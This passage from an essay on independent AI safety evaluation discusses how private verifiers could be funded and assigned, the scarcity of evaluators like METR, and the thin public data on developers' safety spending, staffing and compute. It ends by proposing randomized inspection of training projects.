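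The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports the critics' argument about incentives, but it is not evidence against private auditing itself, because the more honest auditors were still private firms. A state could likewise license several private verifiers, pay them from a common levy and assign them to developers. Verifiers would no longer compete for clients, which would remove some of the competition that Ball values, but they could still develop different methods.

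The shortage of qualified evaluators is a bigger obstacle. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the developers have discussed protecting trade secrets by barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This restriction would further reduce the number of available evaluators and make it harder to notice when one company's safety work is worse than its rival's. Independent funding is available, though. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

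### What developers disclose about their effort

Public data on safety spending are too limited to show whether outside oversight leads developers to invest less or more in safety themselves. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, a large sum for a new field, but the five-year total is only about 0.2% of the $517 billion upper estimate for the computing agreements it made in eleven months. The $1 billion is planned spending and excludes what Anthropic spends on its own safety teams.

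Staffing figures are even less useful. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on AI safety, but the ratio means little without a definition of either group. The best-known figures on computing power are OpenAI's 20 percent pledge of 2023 and its later estimate of what monitoring requires. Neither gives the share of OpenAI's total computing power that goes to safety.

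No frontier developer seems to publish annual figures, on a fixed definition, for the money, staff and computing power it devotes to safety. An evaluator with access like METR's could collect these figures privately and publish only the changes, which would protect most trade secrets. To learn whether inspection causes the changes, evaluators could borrow a method from the American workplace inspectors and choose at random which training projects to examine closely. They could then compare the staff hours and tests the developer devoted to those projects with what it devoted to the rest. The developer would have to announce the choice early enough for its teams to react. Teams might copy each other, so the comparison would probably understate the effect, but it would still be better evidence than anything available in December 2026.
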